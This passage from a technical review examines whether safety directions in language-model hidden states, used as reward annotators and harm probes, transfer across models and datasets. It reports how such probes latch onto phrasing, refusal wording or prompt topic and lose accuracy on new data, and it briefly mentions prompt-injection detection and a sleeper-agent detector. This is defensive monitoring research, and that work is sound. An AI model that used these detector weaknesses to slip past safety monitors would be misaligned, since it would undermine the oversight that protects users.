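| 5 | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 1.21 | 1.52 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.36 | 2.34 | −0.11 |
| Average | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 0.15 |

The headline comparison uses ten bins, which favours the 7B annotator because that is its best setting on both datasets. Averaged over the five settings, the 13B annotator was slightly ahead on Harmless and about a point behind on Safe-RLHF. There is no obvious reason why seven bins should fail to help on Safe-RLHF when five and ten do, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. The 13B annotator may well be worse on Safe-RLHF, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

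The gain in accuracy is also a doubtful measure of whether margins track safety. On Safe-RLHF, LEGEND's margins had a rank correlation of −0.08 with those from three extra reward models, so the two methods ordered the pairs in almost unrelated ways. Yet they improved the reward models by similar amounts, 2.34 and 2.62 points. Each method may have captured something different and useful, or much of the gain may come from requiring a wider gap between the two scores, regardless of which pairs get the larger margins. Assigning LEGEND's ten values to the pairs at random would help to separate these explanations, but the paper has no such control. The closest comparison in the paper is a version that uses the distance between the two embeddings without projecting it onto the safety direction. With the 7B annotator, this version raised accuracy by 0.67 points on Harmless and lowered it by 1.04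 on Safe-RLHF, so the projection probably contributes something.

### Choosing an annotator by kurtosis

Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the shape of the 13B annotator's margins, which cluster near the middle. They measure this with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. The 7B annotator's margins had a kurtosis of 0.33 on Harmless and 0.17 on Safe-RLHF, against 2.91 and 1.26 for the 13B annotator. These must be values of excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution, because ordinary kurtosis is never below 1. Feng and colleagues suggest choosing the annotator whose margins have the lower kurtosis.

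This rule would be convenient because it requires no safety labels. But the only evidence for it comes from the two annotators and two datasets that suggested it, and the explanation behind it doesn't work for the main results. Those results use equal-size bins, which depend only on the order of the raw margins. Compressing the margins without changing their order could change the kurtosis a lot, but every pair would stay in the same bin and the reward model would receive the same numbers. The shape of the distribution can matter only without bins, and in that setting the 13B annotator did at least as well as the 7B on both datasets. High kurtosis might still go along with a poor ordering, but testing this would take many more annotators.

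### Agreement with people

A more direct test of the margins is whether people would give similar ones. Feng and colleagues had three people grade 100 pairs from each dataset, with the majority vote deciding. The options were that the chosen reply was negligibly better (or the grader was unsure), slightly better, or distinctly superior. They sorted LEGEND's margins from the 7B annotator into three matching bins. These are the results for Harmless, in per cent:

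| LEGEND's grade | People: negligible | People: slight | People: distinct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 22 | 7 | 8 | 37 |
| Slight | 14 | 14 | 5 | 33 |
| Distinct | 14 | 5 | 11 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 26 | 24 | 100 |

LEGEND's grades match people's in 47% of cases (22 + 14 + 11) on Harmless and 46% on Safe-RLHF. Margins from three extra reward models matched people less often, 29% and 30% of the time. But people chose "negligible" for 50% of the Harmless pairs and 59% of the Safe-RLHF pairs, so giving every pair that grade would have matched people more often than LEGEND did on both datasets.

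Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect if the two sets of grades had the same totals but were otherwise unrelated. For Harmless, the expected agreement is

0.37 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0.26 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.343

and kappa is (0.47 − 0.343)/(1 − 0.343) = 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same calculation for Safe-RLHF gives 0.14. With 100 pairs, each value has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the agreement on Safe-RLHF is not clearly different from chance. Giving partial credit for near misses does not help, as it changes the two values to 0.16 and 0.14.

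Some of the disagreement comes from how the comparison was set up. LEGEND has to put about a third of the pairs in each bin, which people did not do. Given the totals in the tables, even a perfect ranking would have matched people only about 81% of the time on Harmless and 77% on Safe-RLHF. People were also told to consider relevance, clarity, completeness and tone along with harmlessness. The paper does not report how well the three people agreed with one another, so we don't know what a good score would be.

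Agreement is usually much higher on the simpler question of whether a single reply is harmful. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged whether 50 replies complied with a harmful request, and its verdicts had a kappa of 0.78 with the majority verdict of three people. A similar measure of agreement among the three people was 0.75. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to re-grade a sample of 300 harmfulness verdicts from a Claude model, and the kappa was 0.88. These judges read the text and write an answer, so their agreement is not evidence about safety directions, but it shows that models from different developers can be close to interchangeable for some safety labels.

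Judging how much better one reply is than another seems to be harder for prompted models too. When Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 100 Harmless pairs, it rated the chosen reply distinctly superior in 91 of them, while people did so in 24.

They did not compare the 13B annotator with people, so although the two annotators ordered many pairs differently, we don't know which was closer to human judgement.

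### Is the annotator replaceable, and is safety one feature?

The claim that the annotator is replaceable is true only in a limited sense. The method runs on both models, and most of the reward models still improved with the 13B annotator. But the same paper calls the annotator the main bottleneck on LEGEND's performance, and two of the four reward models did worse on Safe-RLHF with the 13B annotator's margins than with no margins.

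The swap is also a small change, because both annotators are Llama 2 models fine-tuned on the same data. Feng and colleagues say the correlation between the annotators' margins fits Huh and colleagues' finding that different models develop similar representations. But two sizes of one model are about the easiest case for that idea, so we can infer little from the result about replacing Llama with Qwen or Gemma.

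In LEGEND, the annotator writes the harmful replies and computes the embeddings, so changing the annotator changes both the examples used to compute the safety direction and the model that processes them. To isolate the effect of the model, both annotators would need to use the same AdvBench replies.

Feng and colleagues also argue that safety is one unified feature, because their direction worked on datasets with a different mix of harms from AdvBench. In AdvBench, 34% of the questions concern malicious software or security vulnerabilities and 3% concern prejudice or offensive language. In Harmless, the shares are 1% and 32%, and those in Safe-RLHF are similar to Harmless. Across all seven of their categories, about half of the AdvBench questions would have to change category to match either of the other two datasets.

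This is some evidence that the direction is not specific to malware. But the paper doesn't break down the results by category, so we can't tell how large the margins were for prejudice, for example. The largest category, other illegal activities, makes up 37 to 46% of each of the three datasets, and the gains could have come largely from that category.

A direction that tracked refusal would generalise in the same way, because refusals look similar whatever the question. Every harmless example used to find LEGEND's direction is a refusal, and these examples share a template. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) applied a detector to the hidden states of 15 models just after the user's request. The detector mostly tracked whether the model would refuse rather than whether the request was harmful.

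Three examples that Feng and colleagues print from their annotated data fit this explanation. In the first, someone asks for a senator's home address. The original dataset labels "Sure, what's your question?" as the better reply and a polite refusal as the worse one, and the margin is 0.0. In the second, the user praises the Ku Klux Klan. The chosen reply asks why, the rejected reply agrees enthusiastically, and the margin is 0.4. In the third, the chosen reply declines to say when it is best to rob a shop, the rejected reply discusses the question at length, and the margin is 0.9. The more the chosen reply resembles a refusal compared with the rejected one, the larger the margin. A person might well have given the Klan example a larger margin. But the 0.0 arguably corrects a bad label, and three examples are far too few to settle the matter.

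### Later work on other models

Several later studies also grade replies using hidden states and include models from more than one family. All of them fit a new scorer to each model, and none reports how well the scorers from different models agree.

In *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, Du, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with fewer than 5 million parameters on hidden states from each of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The network takes the embeddings of an instruction and several candidate replies and ranks the replies by how similar their output vectors are to the instruction's. Training raises the similarity for safe replies relative to unsafe ones.

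Given one safe and one harmful reply, these rankers chose the safe one 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers trained a ranker on one dataset and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 66 to 93%. But the researchers had selected and labelled the replies by keyword, using words like "Sorry" or "unable" for safe replies and "sure" or "certainly" for harmful ones. A word search would do very well on this test, and the rankers may have learned little more than to spot these words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a related problem with probes on user requests, which in three model families learned superficial patterns and did poorly on new kinds of data.

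On questions about social bias, where refusal words are presumably less useful, Du and colleagues' rankers averaged 52.5% accuracy, barely above guessing. The rankers also helped less consistently when choosing among replies the models had generated under attack. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, accuracy rose from 54 to 63% for Mistral but only from 82.5 to 83.2% for Qwen. On another set, SorryBench, the gains were 21 points for Mistral and 2 for Qwen. The same method can be applied to both model families, but the benefit depends on the model, partly because Qwen's replies to these two sets were already safer.

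Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) report the closest parallel to LEGEND's weak 13B result in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They trained a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state at every layer, combined the classifiers with learned weights, and used the combined classifier to choose the safest of several replies. This cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 41.1 to 25.1% for Llama2-7B and from 26.1 to 14.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 38.4 to 36.3% for Llama2-13B.

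Deng and colleagues found that safe and unsafe replies were more clearly separated in Llama2-13B's hidden states than in the 7B model's, so the 13B's poor results in two studies may not mean that it represents safety badly. Each model was also choosing among its own replies, and the 13B's may have been worse. When they trained the models against a separate 7B reward model instead, the 13B again improved less, reaching 22.6% unsafe replies compared with 17.1% for the 7B.

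*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested detectors for harmful requests on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Performance rose slightly with size, but the smallest model still did well, so size alone is not the explanation either.

How the embedding is computed can matter as much as the model. When Deng and colleagues averaged over all tokens in Llama2-7B instead of using the last one, the share of unsafe replies on one test set rose from 17.7 to 43.4%, according to one of their two safety classifiers. Choosing a reply at random would probably have been better, since the rate without any selection was 35.2%. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* that averaging worked best for grading mathematical solutions. A fair comparison of annotators may therefore require tuning the layer and the averaging method separately for each model.

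Researchers who use hidden states to judge reasoning also refit their scorers for each model. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear scorer trained to identify correct solutions in two Llama models and one Ministral model. The scorer improved answer selection in all three, but the paper lists the need to train it separately for each model as a limitation.

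*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* has the design closest to a proper annotator swap, although it concerns the quality of reasoning rather than safety. Two Qwen3 models and two Llama models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, processed the same solutions, all written by a separate model. Probes on their hidden states then predicted the grades given by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3. In separating good solutions from bad ones, the probes had F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, of about 80 to 90%. Probes on the larger models were not reliably better. For judging fluency on one dataset, the 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 96% and the 8-billion one 93%. Since all four models processed the same texts, correlating their probes' scores would show directly how interchangeable they are, but the paper compares each probe only with DeepSeek-V3.

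## Auditing safety scores across encoders and datasets

Kadadekar compared four encoders as annotators by giving them all the same texts, from three datasets of chatbot replies with safety labels. The encoders are models used here only to compute embeddings. The usual recipe gave a working direction in every encoder, but the directions were often weak, and most got much weaker on a dataset from a different source.

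Two of the encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, are small models trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. The other two are Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Because the four encoders' embeddings have different lengths (384, 768, 896 and 2,048 entries), a direction from one could not be used directly in another. Kadadekar extracted a new direction from each, so the comparison across encoders tests re-extraction.

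People labelled the replies in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, while a jury of language models labelled the part of Aegis 2.0 that Kadadekar used. Kadadekar put all replies to the same prompt in the same split, using 70% of prompts to compute directions, 15% to choose thresholds and 15% to test. From BeaverTails, Kadadekar kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe replies, and from PKU-SafeRLHF only pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply. Kadadekar could not apply this control to Aegis, because only six of its training prompts had both kinds of reply.

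### Why safe examples alone don't give a direction

The audit focused mainly on the score described earlier that uses only the average safe reply. One published detector for sleeper agents (models that misbehave when they encounter a trigger) relies partly on this score.

Suppose every embedding has length 1. Let s be the mean safe embedding, u the mean unsafe embedding, |s| the length of s, and e = s/|s|. A reply's score is its dot product with e. Safe replies score s·e = |s| on average and unsafe ones score u·e, so

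expected gap = |s| − u·e

Safe examples determine |s| but do not constrain u·e. This example pairs the same two safe texts with two different sets of unsafe texts.

| Texts | Embeddings | Mean | Average score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| Unsafe, case 1 | (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, case 2 | (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28) | (0.96, 0) | 0.96 |

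In case 1 the gap is 0.2 and the AUROC is 1. In case 2 the gap is −0.16 and the AUROC is 0. The difference of means is (0.2, 0) in case 1 and (−0.16, 0) in case 2, so it has the right sign in both cases.

Kadadekar proves that this can happen with any set of safe embeddings whose mean has a length between 0 and 1. For any b from 0 to 1, if a share (1 + b)/2 of the unsafe texts is at e and the rest are at −e, their mean is b·e and the gap is |s| − b. The gap is positive if b is smaller than |s| and negative if b is larger.

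The formula fits the real embeddings well. The cosine between the safe and unsafe means ranged from 0.825 to 0.999, so they pointed in nearly the same direction, and the unsafe mean was often longer. In 10 of the 12 combinations of encoder and dataset, the sign of the measured gap correctly predicted whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5. In the other two, the gap was at most 0.005 in size. Reversing the score would help on Aegis and hurt on BeaverTails, so deciding whether to reverse it requires some unsafe examples.

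Unlabelled replies can sometimes take their place. If a share π of them is unsafe, their mean is m = (1 − π)s + πu, and therefore

s − m = π(s − u)

This points the same way as the difference of means, but it shrinks as unsafe replies become rarer, while the sampling error does not. With 29 to 57% unsafe replies, depending on the dataset, this method had AUROCs of 0.563 to 0.710. With 5%, they fell to between 0.460 and 0.563. The same small numbers of unsafe replies (80 to 634) worked better when they were labelled, with AUROCs of 0.571 to 0.791. A developer who has a few hundred labelled replies can run them through every new encoder, which limits how much work mapped transfer would save.

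### Four encoders on three datasets

The table gives the AUROC of the safe mean and of the difference of means on the test replies.

| Encoder | BeaverTails, safe mean | BeaverTails, difference | PKU-SafeRLHF, safe mean | PKU-SafeRLHF, difference | Aegis, safe mean | Aegis, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.533 | 0.588 | 0.491 | 0.668 | 0.358 | 0.772 |
| mpnet | 0.509 | 0.590 | 0.457 | 0.690 | 0.389 | 0.793 |
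| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.545 | 0.617 | 0.501 | 0.716 | 0.381 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.529 | 0.622 | 0.481 | 0.738 | 0.405 | 0.761 |

On the human-labelled datasets, the safe mean ranged from 0.457 to 0.545 and the difference of means from 0.588 to 0.738. The difference of means varied by at most 0.07 between encoders on the same dataset, but by up to 0.20 between datasets with the same encoder. Re-extraction therefore worked about equally well in all four encoders. Kadadekar does not report correlations between the encoders' scores, so we can't tell whether they ranked individual replies alike.

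Earlier work on sentence encoders measured distances between texts instead of directions. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) ran 250 pairs of similar prompts through 11 encoders. One pair asked for the best way to gut a fish and the best way to gut a human. They took lower similarity between a pair's embeddings as a sign that the encoder was better at recognising unsafe prompts.

Raw cosines can't be compared fairly across encoders, because two random prompts had an average cosine of 0.09 in one encoder and 0.72 in another. Kim and colleagues subtracted each encoder's average, a, from the cosine and divided by 1 − a, so that a random pair scores 0 on average and identical embeddings score 1. On this scale, pairs that differed in figurative language averaged 0.36, pairs where the context made one prompt harmless (such as stealing a car in a video game) averaged 0.59, and pairs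 about history averaged 0.64.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote five safe variations on each of 939 unsafe prompts. The average similarity of the closest variation ranged from 0.571 to 0.732, depending on the encoder. Within one family of encoders, this average fell from 0.682 to 0.596 as model size increased from 110 million to 4.9 billion parameters.

A small displacement between the prompts in each pair is enough for a safety direction if it is consistent across pairs. A large one isn't enough on its own, because the safe prompt could be displaced in a different direction each time. In Kadadekar's audit, the cosine similarity between the two class means was 0.997 to 0.999 in the Qwen encoders, much higher than, for example, 0.837 in MiniLM and 0.825 in mpnet on Aegis. Yet the Qwen encoders separated the human-labelled replies better.

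### Length, style and the prompt

An AUROC of 0.6 or 0.7 is not impressive if a trivial score does nearly as well, so Kadadekar tested some simple scores. These used only a reply's length, whether it opened with refusal wording such as "I cannot", or 12 style features, including punctuation, word length and list formatting. Kadadekar combined the style features using logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a linear classifier. The table compares these scores with embedding-based ones, giving ranges across the four encoders.

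| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal wording | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
| Length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Style features | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

The difference of means always beat style, but only by 0.03 to 0.10 AUROC on the human-labelled datasets. The safe mean never beat it. Refusals explain very little of these results. At most 5.1% of the safe replies in any dataset opened with a refusal, and removing those replies changed no AUROC by more than 0.015. This is an advantage over LEGEND, where every safe example was a templated refusal.

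The prompt can be a much bigger confound. If most replies to questions about explosives are unsafe, a score that only detects the topic can do well. To measure this, Kadadekar scored each prompt without its reply, taking its similarity to the average prompt for safe replies minus its similarity to the average prompt for unsafe ones. On the full datasets, before the selection of matched prompts, this score predicted the replies' labels fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.679 to 0.731 for BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

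On the matched replies, the prompt-only AUROC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 for BeaverTails. For PKU-SafeRLHF it was exactly 0.5, because the two replies in each pair share a prompt and so get the same score. On Aegis, which had no matching, it was still 0.621 to 0.649. Some of the high AUROCs on Aegis may therefore reflect which prompts got unsafe replies.

RankOne, a method from an anonymous 2026 conference submission, computes the direction by comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. As Kadadekar describes it, the method takes each prompt that has both kinds of reply, subtracts the unsafe mean from the safe mean, scales the result to length 1, and then averages the scaled vectors. If two prompts have differences of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the ordinary average is (1.5, 0.5), which mostly reflects the first prompt. RankOne gives (0.5, 0.5), so both prompts count equally.

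In Kadadekar's tests, RankOne's AUROC was 0.667 to 0.743 on PKU-SafeRLHF, within 0.005 of the difference of means for every encoder. The small gap is expected because the pairs already balance the prompts. On BeaverTails, where a prompt can have more replies of one kind than the other, RankOne's AUROC was 0.614 to 0.636, which is 0.014 to 0.034 higher than the difference of means. Kadadekar reports transfer between datasets only for the safe mean and the difference of means.

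### Reusing a direction on another dataset

For this test, Kadadekar computed a direction from one dataset and used it to score a second dataset in the same encoder. The table's last column gives this direction's above-chance performance as a share of that achieved by a direction computed from the second dataset's own training replies.

| Direction from | Tested on | AUROC | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
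| BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.648–0.698 | 83–88% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | 0.608–0.641 | 112–126% |
| BeaverTails | Aegis | 0.559–0.682 | 23–62% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis | 0.548–0.662 | 18–55% |
| Aegis | BeaverTails | 0.532–0.560 | 36–67% |
| Aegis | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.544–0.579 | 26–42% |

All 24 transfers were above chance, but the AUROCs were only 0.532 to 0.698. Directions transferred well between BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, although overlapping teams created those two datasets. The PKU-SafeRLHF direction worked better on BeaverTails than BeaverTails' own direction did, perhaps because the PKU-SafeRLHF direction came from twice as many replies. Transfer to or from Aegis lost between a third and four-fifths of the above-chance performance.

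The encoder that did best on one dataset could do worst on another. Of the four directions from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen2.5-3B direction did best on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.738 compared with 0.690 for mpnet. On Aegis, the Qwen2.5-3B direction had the lowest AUROC of the four, at 0.548, and the mpnet direction had the highest, at 0.662.

### What a 5% error rate costs

For each encoder and dataset, Kadadekar set a filtering threshold so that at most 5% of unsafe validation replies would pass as safe, then measured what share of safe test replies passed. A score with no information about safety would also pass about 5% of safe replies.

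The difference of means passed 6.7 to 9.5% of safe replies on BeaverTails, 15.3 to 26.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 18.9 to 29.1% on Aegis. Even in the best case, it blocked 71% of safe replies and passed 6.6% of unsafe ones instead of the intended 5%. The safe mean was worse, passing 0.4 to 8.2% of safe replies. These directions contain some information about safety, but none would be a usable filter by itself.

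### Probes for harmful requests on new data

Researchers have tested probes for users' requests on more models and datasets than probes for models' replies. Many of the request probes look nearly perfect until researchers test them on data from a new source.

*False Sense of Security* trained classifiers on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using ordinary requests from Alpaca and harmful ones from a single dataset. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out requests from the same sources. The classifiers flagged between 0.4% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which was new to them.

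The paper then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in requests while keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original requests recognised only 8 to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%, so the classifiers had largely learned the phrasing of harmful requests. Three of the models classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly when asked directly, so they could recognise harm even though the classifiers' training examples did not separate it from phrasing.

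The directions may still be useful despite these accuracies, because a classifier can rank harmful requests above harmless ones and still call nearly everything harmless if its threshold is badly placed. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the ranking without choosing a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used it to test probes on 18 datasets and four models. With ordinary cross-validation, where training and test requests come from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, it was 0.829 to 0.920, a large drop but still well above chance. Some of the drop may still come from differences in threshold, because the calculation pools scores from a different classifier for each held-out dataset.

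Eleven of Fomin's datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. A classifier could identify a request's dataset from Llama's hidden states 89% of the time. But removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, which suggests that these directions also carried information about safety. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

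On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in data that an AI agent processes, probes trained the same way caught 98.9% of attacks in Llama-3.1-8B and none in Qwen-3.5-2B. Re-extracting a safety direction can therefore succeed in one model and fail in another, even with the same labelled examples.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction in each of 12 small models from four families, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer first removed the final punctuation, because every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request did, so punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99. On harmful requests from two new datasets, the directions' average AUROC was 0.96 against Alpaca and about 0.98 against harmless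 requests chosen because they look harmful.

How the direction is computed may explain part of the contrast with the other studies. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared differences of means with trained linear classifiers in nine models, combining scores from all layers. On familiar benchmarks, the trained classifiers scored 0.954 and the differences of means 0.911. On benchmarks held out of training, both averaged 0.889. The paper also measured class separation, the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. On the three hardest held-out benchmarks, the difference of means kept 92% of its original separation and the trained classifiers kept 31%. The trained classifiers seem to lose more because they exploit details of the training data that do not carry over.

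The method of computing the embedding also matters. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after each request to classify it as malicious or benign, and used the hidden state at the end of that instruction as the embedding. On held-out datasets, this raised the AUROC by 3.8 points for a Llama model, 3.2 for a Gemma model and 0.6 for a Qwen model whose AUROC was already near the maximum. Telling the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much.

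Directions from different datasets initially agreed poorly in Gemma. The instruction raised Gemma's AUROC on a left-out source from 0.74 to 0.93, while the Llama and Qwen models reached 0.93 and 0.96 without it. A new model may therefore score poorly because of how the embedding was taken, even if it represents harm well.

### Controls for a claim of transfer

A study that claims a safety direction transfers should pass these checks:

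- Keep texts that share a prompt or template in the same split, and test on whole datasets that played no part in choosing the direction, layer or threshold.
- Match the two classes closely. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.
- Score the prompt alone, and compare the direction with length, style and word counts. Li and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 on one of their test sets. They also replaced words with synonyms, which lowered their probes' AUROC by only 0.7 points.
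- Compare the transferred direction with the target model's own direction and with a random one, using the same texts.
- Fix the sign before looking at the test labels. For its unsupervised baselines, Llorente-Saguer's study reports whichever is larger, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC. That is reasonable for measuring how much information a score contains, but it would turn the safe mean's 0.358 on Aegis into 0.642 and hide the reversal.
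- Report the detection rate at a low rate of false alarms, with thresholds set separately for each model. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 in Llorente-Saguer's tests but caught only 30% of harmful requests when 1% of harmless ones raised an alarm.
- If the claim is that one annotator can replace another, correlate their scores within each class as well as overall.

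## Whether safety is one direction or several

Even with a perfect map between two models, a safety direction transfers only if it represents the same thing in both. What it represents depends on the examples used to compute it and on which token the embedding comes from. Researchers have studied this by computing separate directions for different kinds of harm, languages and situations. They mostly compare these directions within one model, where the coordinates are shared and cosine similarity is easy to interpret.

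### One direction for each domain

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) tested prompts from eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They also tested hate speech, prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions) and unsafe prompts in 16 languages other than English. They used four text encoders and four text-generating models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

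For each domain, they computed a direction at every layer from 500 prompts, half of them unsafe. The direction was the difference of means adjusted for the spread within each class (S⁻¹d in the earlier notation). They kept the layer where the direction had the highest AUROC on 100 more prompts, then trained a linear classifier on that layer. For each language, they used 200 training prompts. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores on one encoder and on the largest text-generating model.

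| Test | BERT-base | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Law | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Education | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Social media (three parts) | 0.70–0.73 | 0.80–0.83 |
| Prompt injection | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Implicit hate speech (ToxiGen) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 16 languages | 0.60–0.74 | 0.75–0.84 |

If half the prompts are unsafe, labeling every prompt unsafe gives an F1 of 0.67, so the scores for hate speech and for some of the languages are modest. Ermellino and colleagues suggest that hate speech is harder to detect because it is often implied rather than stated.

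The "single direction" in the title refers to a separate direction for each domain and each language. The paper doesn't test the finance direction on legal prompts, or the German direction on Thai ones. It shows that one direction is often enough within a domain, but not that the domains share it. Each of the eight models also has its own directions, so the paper doesn't show that the models share one either.

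The paper also reports a causal test, which is weaker than it sounds. Ermellino and colleagues moved the embeddings of unsafe prompts backwards along the classifier's weight vector w, then asked the same classifier for a new label. Moving an embedding h by a distance a changes its score from w·h + b to

w·h + b − a|w|

If a is large enough, the classifier must label any prompt safe. A random direction has little effect because it is nearly perpendicular to w. The test doesn't measure what the model would write, so it doesn't show that the model itself uses the direction.

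### Fifty-five directions that nearly coincide

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) compared directions for different harms in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. For each of 55 categories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, they trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to separate 10 harmful questions from 10 ordinary Alpaca prompts. The average accuracy on held-out text was 0.90.

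They then used singular value decomposition to measure how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors effectively occupy. This method finds the line that captures as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible, then the best line perpendicular to it, and so on. In every layer but one, the first line captured at least 95% of the total. A vector with 95% of its squared length along a line is about 13 degrees away from it, so the 55 directions were almost the same. Qwen2-7B showed a similar but weaker pattern.

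Ermellino and colleagues found that one direction is usually enough for each domain, and Shah and colleagues found that directions for different harms can be nearly the same. These findings are compatible, despite the papers' titles. There are two reasons to doubt that a single direction covers all harm, although the findings together might suggest it.

The part that the 55 probes share may not represent harm. Every probe contrasts questions from the same harm dataset with prompts from Alpaca, so all of them can pick up any general difference between the two sources. Suppose each kind of harm moves the embedding by 1 along its own coordinate, while the harm dataset's phrasing moves every question by 5 along a common coordinate. The directions for two kinds of harm are then (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), and their cosine is 25/26, or 0.96. With 55 such directions, the best-fitting line through the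 origin would capture 96% of the squared length, even though it represents almost entirely phrasing.

Shah and colleagues listed the ten words that scored highest on some of their probes. The lists for weapons and for data theft shared nine words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which suggest news reports more than harm. The probes' accuracy fell to 0.65 in tests of separating new harmful requests from maths questions.

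Second, a model may represent harm along more than one direction, even within a single category. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the data and trained new probes on what remained, accuracy stayed high. The second set of 55 directions was also nearly one-dimensional, though less so than the first. At least two perpendicular directions therefore separate the classes, and either might be the dominant one in another model.

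The main direction affects behaviour. Steering Llama away from the harmful end raised the share of safe replies to one set of harmful requests from 89% to as much as 100%, but slightly lowered general knowledge scores. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen, it reduced harmful replies but did not eliminate them.

Maruyama and Pace found more variety in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory project on the Olmo 3 7B model. They computed a difference of means for each of seven kinds of harm, using 1,000 prompts per kind, and found a shared component but no single direction. The direction for privacy violations stayed furthest from the others throughout training. Near the very start of training, before the model could have learned much, the directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9. Rewriting the test prompts with different words reduced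 this to between 0.6 and 0.8, so much of the early signal came from vocabulary.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Chatbots refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a safety direction computed from ordinary examples could represent harm, refusal or both.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They looked at the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that a chat template adds to end the user's turn.

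Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the instruction, a model's hidden states for harmful requests lay close together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, the hidden states grouped by the model's behaviour, so accepted harmful requests lay near accepted harmless ones. A difference of means taken at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and one at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

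Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the directions do different things. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". A direction that makes the model treat the request as harmful should lead it to answer "Certainly", while one that only makes it refuse should favor "No", which resembles an ordinary refusal.

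The model had to answer "Certainly" if a request was harmful and "No" if it was not. For a request to make a cake, it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The result for a request to make a bomb was more informative. Adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No", whereas a direction that made the request seem more harmful would have left the answer unchanged.

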